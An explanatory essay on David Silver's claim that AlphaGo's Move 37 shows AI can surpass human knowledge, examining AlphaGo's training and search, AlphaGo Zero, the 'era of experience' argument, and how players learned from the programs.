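# David Silver on AlphaGo's Move 37 as evidence that AI can surpass human knowledge

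## How AlphaGo came to play Move 37

Move 37 is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, and Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. They played the game in Seoul on 10 March 2016, as part of a five-game match. Professionals thought that no human would have chosen the move. AlphaGo won the game, and Move 37 has since become a standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the move signalled that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems had arrived.

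David Silver led the AlphaGo project, which he began with his colleague Aja Huang in 2013, according to IT Brew (2025). He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its valuation at $5 billion.

Silver has long cited Move 37 as evidence that machines learning from their own experience can discover things that human data does not contain. His argument involves four claims: that the move was new, that it was good, that it came from experience and not from human data, and that the same can happen outside games. All four depend to some degree on how the program arrived at the move.

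### The move and the match

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Players usually stake out the corners and sides first because they need fewer stones to enclose space there. They describe a stone's position by counting lines in from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line mostly secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth line gives up some of that security for influence over the centre.

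A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press the opponent towards the edge. The opponent can push along their own line and take the territory underneath, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. When the defender's stone is on the third line, the attacker plays on the fourth, and each push gives the defender about two points, one for each intersection between the new stone and the edge. A shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, gives the defender about three points per push. Teachers traditionally considered that too much territory to concede, so players learned to make their shoulder hits on the third or fourth line.

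AlphaGo played Black in game two. With move 36 Lee placed a stone on the fourth line, near the middle of the right side, and AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit on the fifth. Quartz's *It’s not a human move*, published that week, reported that the move was so at odds with 2,500 years of Go history that some took it for a glitch. The headline quotes Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October. Fan also called the move beautiful. Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English and holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, described it as "creative" and "unique". An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, was more measured, calling it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and praising Lee's answer equally.

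Lee took an unusually long time to play that answer. He pushed towards the centre, right beside the black stone, and AlphaGo extended in the same direction. After one more white move, AlphaGo played in another part of the board.

Lee resigned after 211 moves. Accounts of the game differ. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report calls it very even throughout, and An thought the lead had changed hands several times. Lee said he had never felt ahead and was "speechless", according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Hassabis said AlphaGo's own estimate had pointed to a win from about the midway point, when the commentators still could not tell who was leading. We therefore can't tell from the result alone how much Move 37 contributed to the win.

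AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only game four (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Lee later said that he had thought of the program as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw Move 37. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, quotes his conclusion: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

### What the networks learned from

Go has far too many possible games for a program to search them all. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program must choose which continuations to examine and must judge positions long before the game ends. AlphaGo used neural networks for both tasks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the training of the version that beat Fan Hui.

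DeepMind began with a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being played. It was trained on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. Training adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the human had made in each position, and did not yet reward winning. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.

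The team then copied this network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The copy played against earlier versions of itself (self-play), with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. After one day and 1.28 million games, the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

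Silver and his team used the improved network mainly to produce training data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. They had first tried to train a value network on the human games, but it memorised the results of particular games and did badly on new ones. So they generated 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. In each game, the human-trained network played the first part, the program then made one legal move at random, and the improved network played both sides to the end. They trained the value network only on the position just after the random move and the game's final result. This training matters for Move 37 because it covered positions that followed moves no expert had picked.

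AlphaGo also judged positions by random playouts, in which it quickly finished the game with rough moves and recorded who won. This required a much simpler policy, which the team trained on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. That policy matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.

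The original policy network and the playout policy learned directly from human data. The value network learned from it indirectly, since the self-play started from a copy of a network that imitated people. During games, the original, human-trained network proposed candidate moves for AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues found that it worked better in the search than the stronger network improved by self-play, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. In their internal tournament, AlphaGo's rating was 2,890 points, and it fell to 2,077 when a simpler pattern-based policy replaced the human-trained network. On that scale, a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games.

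Lee faced a later version of the program than the October 2015 one described above. DeepMind disclosed the main changes in 2017. The networks were larger and had trained for longer, and they ran on 48 of Google's own AI chips instead of 176 graphics processors. The value network learned from fast games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself, and the team repeated that cycle several times. These changes gave self-play a bigger role than in the published version, but the program still relied on human data. Okun, reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen in 2017, wrote that the networks of both versions had trained on hundreds of thousands of skilled human games, which describes the policy network well but the value network only loosely. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one of the developers said in an interview at the start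 of game two that the same version would play all five games.

### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo chose its moves with a tree search, not with its networks alone. The search looked ahead through possible continuations and combined their evaluations. It ran many simulations, each starting from the position on the board and following a line of play through the tree of positions examined so far. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position with both the value network and a random playout, giving the two results equal weight. It then used the combined result to update a running average for every move on that line.

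At each step of a simulation, the program has to decide which move to follow. It takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
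- N is the number of simulations that have already tried the move.
- N_total is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. It was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

Everything after Q is a bonus for exploration. It starts large for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and shrinks as simulations go through them. For a move that the search has not tried, N stays at zero while N_total keeps growing, so the bonus rises slowly however small P is. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. Silver and colleagues chose this over playing the move with the highest Q because Q is an average, which a few outliers can distort.

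An invented example shows how an unlikely move can win under this rule. Take c = 5 and two candidate moves. The favourite has P = 0.3 and a steady Q of 0.1. The unlikely move has P = 0.0001 and no visits, and its Q therefore stands at 0. Suppose that every simulation so far has gone to the favourite. The scores then develop as follows:

| Simulations so far | Score of the favourite | Score of the unlikely move |
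|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.147 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
| 45,800 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

After about 46,000 simulations, the unlikely move's score matches the favourite's and the search tries it. If its value turns out to be 0.2, its score jumps to about 0.25 and never drops below 0.2, while the favourite's stays near 0.11. Nearly all later simulations then go to the unlikely move, and after about 46,000 more it has more visits than the favourite, so AlphaGo plays it. If its value turns out to be 0 instead, the favourite immediately has the higher score again, and the search does not return to the unlikely move until about 172,000 simulations have run.

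A real search is more complicated, with many candidates whose averages shift as the tree deepens. The published program also adjusted the policy network's probabilities before using them, so P was not exactly the network's output. The calculation still gives a useful order of magnitude. AlphaGo examined roughly 60,000 positions a second, and according to the British Go Association it spent more than a minute on each move in game one. If each simulation adds about one position, 46,000 of them take about a second. A very low P delayed a move's first trial but did not rule it out. As a safeguard for late discoveries, the match version also kept searching when the most visited move was not the one with the highest Q.

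Under the formula, a move with a low probability can be chosen without a very high Q. Given enough simulations, the search tries almost any legal move, and after that the move's Q only has to stay clearly above those of the alternatives. In the example, Q values of 0.2 and 0.1 correspond to estimated winning chances of 60% and 55%. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers instead that Move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome its low probability. Bailey also notes that the playouts involve chance, so it is uncertain whether the same program would have played the same move every time.

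### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Accounts of Move 37 usually include the figure one in 10,000, which comes from DeepMind. Google DeepMind says the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", but doesn't specify by whom.

The one-in-10,000 figure for Move 37 estimates how likely a strong human player was to choose that move in that position. It is the move's probability, P, which during a game came from the network trained to predict human moves. It is not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, and it doesn't measure the move's quality, which the program assessed separately as Q. DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's winning move in game four.

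The estimate is also less exact than it looks. It describes the players whose games the network was trained on, who were strong regulars on an internet server but mostly below Lee's level. The 57.0% accuracy is how often the network's first choice matched the human's, and a network can do well on that test while being unreliable about very rare moves. It might easily confuse a one-in-10,000 move with a one-in-1,000 move. Even if the estimate is right, it means only that humans would rarely play the move, which is a weaker claim than that no human ever would.

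The number matters to Silver's argument because it came from the part of AlphaGo that imitated people. That part gave the move almost no weight, but the search chose it anyway because of its evaluations, which came half from a value network trained on self-play and half from playouts with a policy learned from human games.

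## What Silver concludes from the move

By itself, AlphaGo's choice of such an unlikely move shows only that the program departed from human habit. Silver's conclusion that machines can surpass human knowledge depends on all four of his claims: that the move was new, that it was good, that it came from the program's own learning, and that the same process can make discoveries in other fields.

Silver often makes several of these claims at once, but a reader can accept some and reject others. A program that picks moves at random will play many new moves, but nearly all of them will be bad. Professionals sometimes find moves that are both new and good while relying heavily on what other people taught them, so a move's novelty and quality don't show whether it came from human knowledge. And a method might make discoveries only in Go, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

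### A view older than the move

Silver favoured learning from experience long before AlphaGo existed. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he started working on computer Go around 2003. Go programs at the time combined hand-written knowledge about openings, endgames and common patterns with specialised searches. In 2000, a nine-year-old had beaten the best of them despite giving it nine free moves.

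Silver thought this approach had a limit, because a system became more brittle as people put more knowledge into it. He chose reinforcement learning for his PhD because he believed a program could pass human level only by working things out for itself. He told Fridman that when a system tries something and sees whether it helps, the resulting knowledge is "verified", and no third party has to say what is right. In 2025 he made much the same point about training language models.

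Silver had the idea for AlphaZero, a later program that learned Go, chess and shogi without any human games, on his honeymoon, before the match with Lee. Move 37 therefore gave him a public example of something he already expected, rather than leading him to his view. His earlier expectation doesn't weaken the move as evidence, but it may help explain why he relies on it so heavily.

### What he says about Move 37

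In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go from self-play alone. Silver presented it as free of the limits of human knowledge, which is a claim about where a program's ability comes from. His fullest account of Move 37 itself is in the Fridman interview, where he makes the first three claims in quick succession.

Silver first points to the move's novelty. He said it broke a rule that Go players learn from a young age, and that some players were so shocked they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

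Silver also called the move "brilliant" and said that the pattern it made in the middle of the board "ended up winning the game". This claim is stronger than the record of the game supports, since strong players disagreed for most of the game about who was ahead. His better reason is that human players now consider the move reasonable and it has become part of Go knowledge, but this doesn't show that the move was brilliant or that it won the game.

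Silver said of Move 37 that "computers discovered this idea" and that it lay outside human knowledge of the game. He acknowledged that AlphaGo had used human games, calling them "an expedient step" that let the team go faster and study the neural networks separately from the reinforcement learning. He said the goal from the beginning was a system that learned for itself. On his account, the discovery did not come from the human data that helped build the program.

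Silver put the claim more carefully in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in the collection *Lessons from David Silver*. He said that AlphaGo "tried something new which didn't come from examples". The low probability that the human-trained network gave the move supports this, since it shows that the examples favoured other moves. His statement is also compatible with human data having shaped the judgements that the search relied on, a point that the stronger wording about computers discovering the idea tends to obscure.

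### Creativity as trial and error

Silver also uses Move 37 to argue that computers can be creative. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he said that AlphaZero exhibits "the essence of creativity". A year later he told Fridman that by creativity he meant discovering something unknown and unexpected, outside our norms, and he called Move 37 a clear example.

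Under Silver's definition, a simple program can be creative if it finds something people didn't know. It doesn't need to have intentions or know that it has done something unusual. This helps reconcile two reactions to AlphaGo that seem to conflict. Lee concluded from the move that the program was creative, while a DeepMind engineer in the documentary *AlphaGo* calls it "really a very, very simple program". *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes both and basically agrees with the engineer. Dean, who teaches a reinforcement learning course at Cornell, notes that most of AlphaGo's components are familiar to students on the course.

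Taken literally, the definition also covers terrible moves, which can be unknown, unexpected and outside our norms too. Silver rules them out when he describes self-play. At every stage, he said, the system plays according to its current norms, tries something different, and keeps it if it works. He called each step a "micro discovery" and said that millions happen during training. His examples included sacrificing stones and playing "shoulder hits on the fifth line". If a system does this for long enough, Silver argued, nobody should be surprised when some of its discoveries are new to people.

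This argument is about how the move arose, and it makes Move 37 look like one visible case of something routine. But it describes AlphaZero better than AlphaGo, the program that played Lee. In AlphaZero, self-play trains the network that proposes moves, so the network learns to propose a shoulder hit that keeps working. AlphaGo's network had learned from people, and the search found Move 37 during the game despite that training. Silver was answering a question about AlphaZero at this point in the interview, and he moved between the two programs without distinguishing them.

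Silver also saw no practical limit to how far self-play could go. He made a testable prediction to Fridman that a future version of AlphaZero run with much more computing power would beat the earlier version 100–0, and that a still later version would beat that one by the same score. He expected this to continue for at least his lifetime.

Part of Silver's confidence came from mathematics. In a two-player game like Go, a program with enough memory to represent every position separately can keep improving until it plays perfectly, even if correcting one error sometimes introduces another. No real computer has that much memory, so the guarantee is only theoretical, even in Go. It also depends on fixed rules and a definite result, so it offers little direct support for the claim about other fields.

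Silver based that claim on the generality of the method. He said the team had removed human knowledge from the program partly so that they could "plug it into" something totally different. He cited two papers by outside researchers who had applied AlphaZero's methods, one to finding ways to synthesise chemicals and the other to quantum computing. He also called AlphaZero "just a step", because the real world is messy and nobody gives an agent its rules.

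### The era of human data

By 2025 Silver was applying the argument to large language models (LLMs), which most of the field had turned to. These are neural networks that first learn to predict human text and often get further training by reinforcement learning. On 10 April he discussed them with the mathematician Hannah Fry in *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast that spends about five minutes on Move 37. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) quotes Silver's conclusion from the episode about AI in general, which is that systems will need to "figure things out for themselves" to go beyond what humans know.

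Silver set out the full case that year with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning whom he had approached to supervise his PhD. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide recent AI into three eras:

| Era | What systems mainly learned from | What it achieved | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trial and error in games and other simulators | Superhuman play in Go, chess and other games | A way to handle open-ended problems without one clear reward |
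| Human data | Human text, examples and preferences | Competence across a huge range of tasks | The ability to discover knowledge for itself |
| Experience | The results of an agent's own actions | Still to come when they wrote | |

Silver and Sutton write that "something was lost" when the field moved from simulation to human data: an agent's ability to discover its own knowledge. Their example is the new strategies that AlphaZero found in chess and Go, which changed how people play. They don't name Move 37. AlphaZero is a better example for their argument because it learned without human games, so its discoveries can't be credited to them. They expect the era of experience to combine this ability with the breadth of LLMs.

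In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton give two main reasons why human data cannot be enough. First, they thought that AI developers had used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon would, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing. Second, existing data cannot contain theorems, technologies or scientific findings that nobody has yet thought of. The first reason is a forecast about a particular technology, and it could be wrong without affecting the second.

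Move 37 partly illustrates this second reason. A program that perfectly imitated strong players would almost never have played the move. But AlphaGo started from imitation and found the move by adding self-play and search. The example shows that a system can go beyond its human data, but not that it has to learn without such data.

### The ceiling set by human raters

Developers of LLMs already used reinforcement learning in 2025, but Silver and Sutton consider that version inadequate because of how the reward is usually set. A person rates a system's answer, or compares several answers, before anyone has acted on them and seen what happens. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement". Training then makes highly rated answers more common. If the system produces a better strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate, it gets a low reward and training makes that strategy rarer. They conclude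 that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

Silver's remedy is a grounded reward, which is based on measured consequences. A health assistant's reward could depend on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a materials-design system's reward could depend on measurements of strength. People can still provide a grounded reward if they judge an action after experiencing its consequences. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is doing this, while an expert who approves the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

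In Go, the grounded reward is the result of the game. As an invented example, suppose that in some position a conventional move wins 55% of the time and a strange shoulder hit wins 60%. A professional estimates the conventional move's chances correctly but gives the shoulder hit only 40%. Training on the professional's estimates would favour the conventional move, and more training would only reinforce this error, whereas training on game results would eventually favour the shoulder hit.

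Finding the better move this way takes many games, however. After 100 games with each move, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, more than the true gap of 5. After 10,000 games with each, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the better move is clear. AlphaGo could play that many games because it played against itself quickly. A grounded reward can correct an expert's mistake, but it may take far more trials than the expert would need.

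Kahn, not Silver and Sutton, applies the rater argument to Move 37. He writes that the kind of evaluators who train LLMs might have given the move a thumbs-down because it looked like a mistake to experts, and he presents this as the reason "purists such as Silver" want AI to learn from scratch. This explanation fits Silver's argument, but it is Kahn's, and the article does not quote Silver giving it.

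The example is also less clear-cut than Kahn suggests when he says that all the experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake. Fan Hui and Michael Redmond both spoke well of it, so some raters would have marked it down and others might not have. The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't show how people would have rated the move, because people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had. Move 37 is therefore stronger evidence of a limit on imitating people than of a limit on learning from their ratings.

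Move 37 fits another part of the paper more closely. Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals over long periods, and they point out that a step may do harm in the short term and still contribute to success. A reward for immediate territory would have discouraged the move, but AlphaGo's reward depended only on who won.

Outside games, there is often no single result to aim for. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward by choosing and combining measurements. If the goal is to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's satisfaction at the top and the measurements below. This would let a small amount of human data guide a large amount of learning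 from experience.

So the paper leaves people with a substantial role. Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a gathering of mathematicians and computer scientists, in September 2025 that giving a system existing human knowledge doesn't answer AI's "deepest question", which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. But he was similarly cautious about where to use reinforcement learning. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports that he advised using it where mistakes are small, so that a system can learn from them and avoid big ones.

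Two months later, Silver (2025) sounded more certain. In the abstract of his Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience*, he called the move away from human data "inevitable". His examples are AlphaZero, the mathematics program AlphaProof, and DiscoRL, a system that discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any that people had designed. All three learn from experience, and AlphaProof and DiscoRL do so outside board games, where the claim about other fields needs support.

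### Starting without human data

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, which he had formed the previous November. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Google Cloud (2026), the company's main computing supplier, described it as the largest seed round in European history. According to a person Kahn interviewed, Silver wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

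The plan is more radical than what the 2025 paper proposes. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that will use no pre-training or human data and will learn everything, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, by acting in an environment. They expect it to be able to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin are investors in the company, so they are describing an ambition, not results.

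In a 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel. He also gave the example of a language model that learns from people who believe the earth is flat and continues to describe it as flat. Silver and Sutton had similarly argued that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton argued that a system that cannot do this becomes an "echo chamber" for what people already believe.

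The flat-earth example assumes that a model can only repeat the conclusions in its data, but human records also contain observations. Flat-earthers might have recorded that ships disappear hull first over the horizon, or that the earth casts a round shadow on the moon during an eclipse. A model that reasoned well could infer that a round earth fits these observations better. It would still need someone to make new observations where the old ones didn't settle the question, and Silver's argument is much harder to reject on that narrower point.

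Silver has acknowledged some limits to starting from nothing. *Lessons from David Silver* quotes him telling WIRED in an earlier interview that "you never truly have a blank slate", because a learning system has to begin with some assumptions. On Google DeepMind's podcast, he said he could not guarantee that any reinforcement learning algorithm is powerful enough to reach general intelligence.

Move 37 only partly supports the plan to do without human data. AlphaGo learned from the results of games, as Silver recommends, but it also learned from human data. Its training was closer to the approach in the 2025 paper, where a little human data can guide a great deal of experience, than to that of a superlearner that starts without human data.

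## Whether Go supports the claim

AlphaGo also learned from human games, so Move 37 can't show what a machine learns from experience alone. A cleaner test is to train a program without those games and see whether it still surpasses people and departs from their habits. DeepMind ran that test in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that beforehand he had given self-play alone about a 50–50 chance of matching the earlier systems.

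### Learning Go without human games

Silver and his team describe AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The program started with the rules of Go and a neural network set to random values. The network did the work of both the policy network and the value network, and its only input was the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. The team dropped the random playouts and the hand-made descriptions of the board that earlier versions had used.

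For each move in self-play, the program ran a tree search guided by the network. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast of the result, v, with the actual result, z. The second compares the probability the network gave each move, p, with the share of the search's simulations that went to that move, π. The third discourages large weights in the network. Because the search usually picks better moves than the network alone, the network learns from a stronger player than itself. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

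The program also needs a way to try moves to which the network assigns a low probability. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives 1,600 simulations per move in training. With the selection formula that AlphaGo used and c = 5, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have an exploration bonus of only 0.02 by the end of the search, so the program would rarely try it. AlphaGo Zero therefore added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search. With the textbook's settings, the noise raises a given move's probability by a percentage point or more in roughly one position in 50, which is enough for the search to try it. If the move does well, training raises the probability that the network assigns to it.

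Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

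The 100–0 score is less informative about human data than it seems, because the two programs differed in many other ways. AlphaGo Master, a version from early 2017 that had also started from human games, is a fairer comparison. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The versions' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, were as follows:

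| Version | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above the version that played Lee, but Master had already gained 1,119 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better networks and training rather than from giving up human games. AlphaGo Zero does show that a program can reach this level without human games.

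The team also ran a more controlled comparison, training one network to imitate professionals' moves and another by self-play. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book that explains the experiment, says the imitating network was stronger at first but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours. The self-play network was always worse at predicting experts' moves, yet it became about 500 points stronger, enough to win roughly 95% of games. After about 15 hours, it was also better at predicting who had won the experts' games.

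This is better evidence for Silver than Move 37. A network that matches human moves less often might just be playing badly, but this one played better and judged positions more accurately, so at least some of its disagreements with the experts must have been improvements. However, the experiment tests pure imitation, and AlphaGo had already gone beyond that by adding search and self-play.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and by 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. It also found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players learn. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played a deep corner invasion that professionals also use, and it later came to prefer a new variation. The program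 reached some human conclusions without being shown them and then went beyond them, as we would expect if Silver is right.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi. Silver told Fridman that it beat the strongest existing shogi programs the first time his team ran it on the game, with no adjustments. At Go, it also beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60 games to 40.

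### What the programmers built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought this was overstated. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he points out that the programmers supplied the rules, the board layout and the tree search. They also chose convolutional layers, a network design that recognises a pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. The team left this procedure out for chess, where it would not work, so people were still deciding what suited each game. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, was also a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper.

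Marcus concludes that AlphaGo shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He contrasts it with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, without built-in rules or tree search. He suspects the Atari system would have failed at Go.

According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 points weaker without search. That would put the network alone at roughly 3,200, close to the rating of the version that beat Fan Hui with search. So Marcus is right that a large part of the program's strength depended on search, which it hadn't learned, but the learned network was strong enough on its own for professional-level play.

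His objection works better against the phrase "blank slate" than against Silver's claim about discovery. Tree search is a way of comparing moves. It includes no information about whether a shoulder hit on the fifth line is a good move, and neither do convolution or the board's symmetry. People told the program how to look for good moves, and it learned which moves were good from the results of its games.

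Later systems also removed some of what Marcus listed. AlphaZero did not use the rotations and reflections, even in Go. Its successor, MuZero, learned a model of each game and used that to look ahead instead of the rules. Silver said in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that MuZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi just as quickly, and it also did well on Atari games. But MuZero still used a tree search that people had designed. Marcus's other worry, that success in board games is weak evidence about different kinds of problems, is harder to answer with results from Go.

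### How good Move 37 was

AlphaGo Zero is evidence about where good moves may come from, but it doesn't show whether Move 37 was one of them. AlphaGo's own search rated the move highly. However, the 1,446-point gap implies that the version that played Lee would win only about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. That version must have made many choices that a stronger program would reject, so its high rating of Move 37 isn't enough to show that the move was good.

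The professionals' verdicts don't settle the matter either. An Younggil reserved the word "brilliant" for moves 151, 157 and 159 of the same game. Commentators took move 167 for a blatant mistake, but An suggested that it might be better understood as "a declaration of victory", since AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Someone who evaluated its moves by counting territory could easily misjudge them.

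A more direct test is to give the position to a stronger program and compare its estimated winning chances after Move 37 and after the best alternative. KataGo, a free program that plays far above human level, makes this possible for anyone. The answer would depend on what "good" means:

- **Sound:** Move 37 leaves Black with about as good a chance as any other move.
- **Best:** Every other move is worse.
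- **Decisive:** Black would probably have lost without it.

Silver has suggested that the move was decisive, but his argument requires only that it was sound. Strong players would almost never choose it, so if it was even as good as the usual moves, people had overlooked a good option. AlphaGo won the game and professionals have since accepted the idea, which is reasonable evidence that the move was sound.

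A professional may well have played a similar shoulder hit before 2016. That would weaken the claim that a computer discovered the idea, but not the claim that most players had wrongly dismissed it.

### What players learned from the programs

If programs find good moves that people have missed, people should be able to learn from them, and early reports suggested that they could. Fan Hui said that playing AlphaGo had made him better, and his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 within months. Silver told Fridman that Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, had credited his improvement to studying AlphaZero's games. According to Communications of the ACM, Silver thought AlphaZero had taught chess players to worry less about counting pieces, because it often gave up material for a long-term advantage.

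Shin and colleagues studied the wider effect on professional play in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have played. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and those new moves became better.

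This is good evidence that the programs changed professional Go, but it doesn't show whether players understood the programs' moves or just copied them. A player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program grades the moves. The study also measures the effect of everything players took from these programs, so it can't isolate the effect of Move 37.

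Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They extracted patterns from AlphaZero's chess network and kept those that were missing from human games and that another network could learn. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved. The sample is tiny, and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what AlphaZero learned through self-play.

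However, unfamiliar moves aren't a reliable sign that a program learned without people. Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national Go team, said AlphaGo's style had at first felt almost alien. After seeing a few of AlphaGo Zero's games, his team had the impression that it played more like a human than its predecessors, even though, unlike them, it was trained without human games.

### Delusions and trust

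AlphaGo also made strange moves that were bad. Silver told Fridman that in about one game in five it developed what the team called a delusion, a gap in its knowledge that made it misjudge the position for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human unless it had a delusion, in which case, Silver said, "the opposite was true". The team knew this rate before the match, and Silver predicted a 4–1 win on that basis.

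His prediction came true, but that doesn't strongly confirm the one-in-five rate. If each game had an independent 20% chance of a delusion, and AlphaGo lost every game with a delusion and won the rest, it would lose exactly one of five games 41% of the time and none 33% of the time.

AlphaGo lost game four. It was ahead by its own estimate when Lee played move 78, wedging a white stone between black ones in the centre. Hassabis said during the game that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake but that its estimate didn't drop until around move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of odd moves and eventually resigned. Lee's move was as unlikely as Move 37 by the one-in-10,000 measure that made the earlier move famous, and AlphaGo had not anticipated it.

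In game five, the team became convinced that AlphaGo had another delusion. It predicted a win throughout, and they realised only in the last few moves that it was right. Silver concluded that "you have to have faith in your systems" once they exceed your own judgement.

Games four and five don't support that lesson very well. In both, AlphaGo was confident while making moves that people found hard to assess. Trusting it would have been a mistake in game four and correct in game five, and even its developers couldn't tell which was which. Move 37 was also hard to judge, and some observers took it for an error. If AlphaGo is right in four games out of five, trusting it is a sensible default, but that doesn't help anyone recognise the game it gets wrong before it is lost.

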